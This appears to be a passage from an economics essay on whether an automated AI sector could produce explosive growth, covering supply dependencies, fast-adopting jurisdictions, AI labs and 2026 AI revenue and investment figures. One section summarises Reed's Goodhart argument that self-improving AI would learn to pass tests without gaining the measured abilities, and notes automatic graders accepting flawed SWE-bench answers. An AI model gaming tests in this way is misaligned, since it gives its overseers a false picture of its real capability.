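Even a small need for outside supplies would soon matter at this pace. Suppose the sector in the first example needs outside goods, such as copper and construction work, equal to a tenth of its own output. At first, that is only about a thousandth of what the rest of the economy makes. If the sector doubled every year and still needed a tenth, then after about ten years it would need everything the rest of the economy makes.

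Cutting the outside share from a tenth to a hundredth would delay this by only about three and a half years. But if the sector's prices held, total growth would already have exceeded 30 percent for several years by then. So a shortage of outside supplies could end explosive growth without preventing it from starting.

The table gives a rough judgement of what the sector would have to obtain from others, leaving aside how much of each physically exists.

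| What it needs | Who controls it | How the sector might need less help |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Owners and governments | Build where permission comes quickly |
| Materials | Mining and refining companies, often abroad | Run its own automated mines and refineries |
| Finance | Investors and lenders | Reinvest its profits |
| Customers | Firms, households and governments | Start its own businesses and make new products |

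Automation helps most with materials, because robots could do much of the mining and refining. It helps less with permits, since an automated mine needs permission just as a data centre does. The sector could borrow less as it became profitable, but it would first need customers to earn those profits.

These dependencies already affect AI companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. National Memo describes businesses in several parts of the United States that couldn't find construction workers. Deportations caused some of the shortage, and better AI would not reverse them.

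Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu whether a nearly self-sufficient AI economy might appear in one place, like a new Shenzhen in the desert. Erdil thinks the smallest such economy could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as a single city. Modern products depend on thousands of others, so someone who wanted to build an iPhone in the year 1000 would first have to develop most of the technologies invented between then and now.

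Besiroglu adds that it would be much more efficient for AI to use existing suppliers and markets than to start again on "some island". Erdil thinks people imagine isolated AI economies partly because they overestimate how hard it would be to use AI widely. Both therefore expect the fast-growing part of the economy to be closely connected to the rest. That connection makes the growth easier to start, but it also allows more people and institutions to slow it down.

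### One fast-growing country or zone

A country that welcomed automation could provide much of what a separate sector would lack, including fast permits, reserved land and permission for robots to work without human supervision. Erdil expects regulation to be the main obstacle, so he thinks growth rates will differ mostly between legal jurisdictions. Besiroglu mentions the United Arab Emirates as a country whose rules might suit AI especially well, though neither he nor Erdil claims to know which countries will lead.

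A small country would take a long time to change world growth. If one with 0.5 percent of world output grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 2 percent, it would add only 0.14 percentage points to world growth in the first year. World growth would reach 10 percent after about 18 years, and the country's output would overtake the rest of the world's after about 22. If the elasticity of substitution between its products and everyone else's were 2, its export prices would fall as it grew, and overtaking the rest would take about 44 years.

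Trade would help the country get started by letting it buy copper, machines and food without learning to produce them. But trade would also give other governments some power over the country. Erdil suggests that countries trying to restrict AI together might impose sanctions on those that refuse to cooperate. A zone that had to import most of its equipment would be especially vulnerable to them.

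Erdil cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for other countries copying the zone's methods, since a few countries moved first and almost the whole world eventually followed. Competition would push foreign manufacturers to do the same, because they would have to match the zone's low prices or lose customers. Hospitals and builders in other countries would face much less pressure, because patients and home buyers can't easily import what they need.

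People in slower countries would also benefit from cheap imports without adopting anything themselves, which could reduce the pressure for reform. Governments in those countries might also protect local firms with tariffs. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries went on using new technologies less intensively for generations, which is a reason to doubt that every country would catch up.

If one country adopted AI quickly and the others never caught up, world growth could still become explosive, because the fast country's share of world output would keep rising as long as it could buy what it needed. The slowest adopters would cap world growth only if they controlled something the fast country couldn't replace.

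### Progress inside AI laboratories

The smallest version of an automated sector is an AI laboratory where AI does the research. It would need chips, power and money, but few other firms would have to change how they work. AI could then become far more capable while most of the economy stayed the same. The direct effect on output would be small until people used the results.

Besiroglu thinks this picture leaves out too much. He says that calling the coming change an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance changed at the same time, and growth depended on all of these changes.

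Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a sealed laboratory couldn't even produce AI that was better than people at everything. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, so AI that improved itself only against tests would get better at passing them, but not necessarily at the abilities they were meant to measure.

Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Like Patel, he treats code as an exception, because for most jobs the internet contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. A model can write well about a board game and still play it badly. Improving AI's ability to learn from few examples wouldn't help where there are none.

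Simulated practice is limited too, because the laboratory would have to know in advance what counts as success. This is hard even in programming. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the answers that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. It is harder in business, where nobody knows what customers will choose until someone offers them the product. Until then, the information doesn't exist for AI to find.

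Reed goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim that AI has to learn by doing, because he applies that claim even to AI that has fully automated its own research. His argument is convincing for starting a company or deciding which drone design would help an army most. It is weaker for mathematics and AI research, where the laboratory can test many results on its own. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

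AI companies already get a great deal of contact with real work through their customers, although many of those customers keep their most useful data to themselves.

Reed suggests that AI companies may respond by taking over whole industries, one at a time. An AI company that ran its own insurance company wouldn't have to persuade an existing insurer to adopt its models or share its data. It would still need licences, capital and customers, and Reed expects this to take time and a lot of money.

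### How large is the AI sector now?

The combined revenue of the two largest AI developers equals about 0.4 percent of US output. The next table compares their revenue with investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The shares are calculated using US output of about $33 trillion a year, and an error of a trillion dollars would hardly change them.

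| | Amount | Compared with US output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, November 2026 filing | $81 billion | 0.25% |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of November 2026 (unconfirmed) | about $50 billion | 0.15% |
| Four companies' planned investment in 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |
| Their investment in the third quarter, at an annual rate | about $840 billion | 2.5% |

The Anthropic figure comes from a company filing that Ehsan (2026) describes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, along with a warning that growth may slow sharply. The OpenAI figure is less certain. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the run rate didn't grow in October and November. A higher figure of $70 billion that circulated in September included revenue that belonged to OpenAI's partners.

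The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Both companies' revenue includes sales abroad. Revenue also overstates what a company adds to national output, because much of it pays for chips and computing that other companies supply. The investment figures include projects outside the United States and some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

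AI revenue has grown very fast from this small base. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two developers' combined revenue run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The latest figures add up to about $131 billion. If that tripled every year, it would equal US GDP in a little over five years. Revenue growth will have to slow a great deal before then unless the economy is growing explosively.

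Growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by around 47 percent between the second and third quarters, after rising by more than 140 percent the quarter before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Quarterly growth of 47 percent is still very fast for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

### Why data-centre spending isn't yet self-sustaining

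In a self-sustaining loop, the AI sector's output would pay for its expansion and do much of the work involved. Most of the money for that expansion now comes from other sources. Based on the quarterly figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The four large technology companies invested $497 billion in the same period, nearly nine times as much.

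Those companies also earn money from AI through their cloud services and advertising, so the comparison understates the sector's income. But their combined cash from operations, including online shopping, search advertising and office software, only just covered the spending. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts that cash at $498 billion.

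Large technology companies have begun to need outside money to build AI. Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more than they took in during the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million.

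Losses are normal for young companies, and customers want what the data centres provide. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and the company says it can't meet demand. The spending could be the early stage of a self-sustaining loop, but it would look much the same if investors were too optimistic.

National growth figures can't settle the question either. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Building a data centre adds to this figure whether or not the centre ever earns back its cost.

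Much of the equipment also comes from abroad. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians add an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment added about as much to measured growth as AI-related imports subtracted. By this accounting, the spending added little to US growth directly, although it may have encouraged other spending, for example by raising share prices.

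Some of the AI investment also replaced other investment. In the first estimate for the quarter, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent while home building fell by 3.3 percent, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. When builders move from houses to data centres, one sector grows faster but the economy doesn't gain builders. In a loop where robots did the building, the robots would add to the workforce.

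Investment can't grow much faster than the rest of the economy for long unless the economy itself speeds up. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' spending rose by 84 percent in a year. At that rate, with the rest of the economy growing by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, their spending would reach a quarter of US output in about four years. Besiroglu similarly thought developers could increase computing power perhaps another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres, power and chip factories took up a substantial share of world output.

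If AI companies paid for new data centres from their own profits while computing prices fell, that would be better evidence of a loop. A steady decline in the human work needed to build each data centre, chip factory and power station would be even stronger evidence, because the sector could then expand without taking workers from the rest of the economy.
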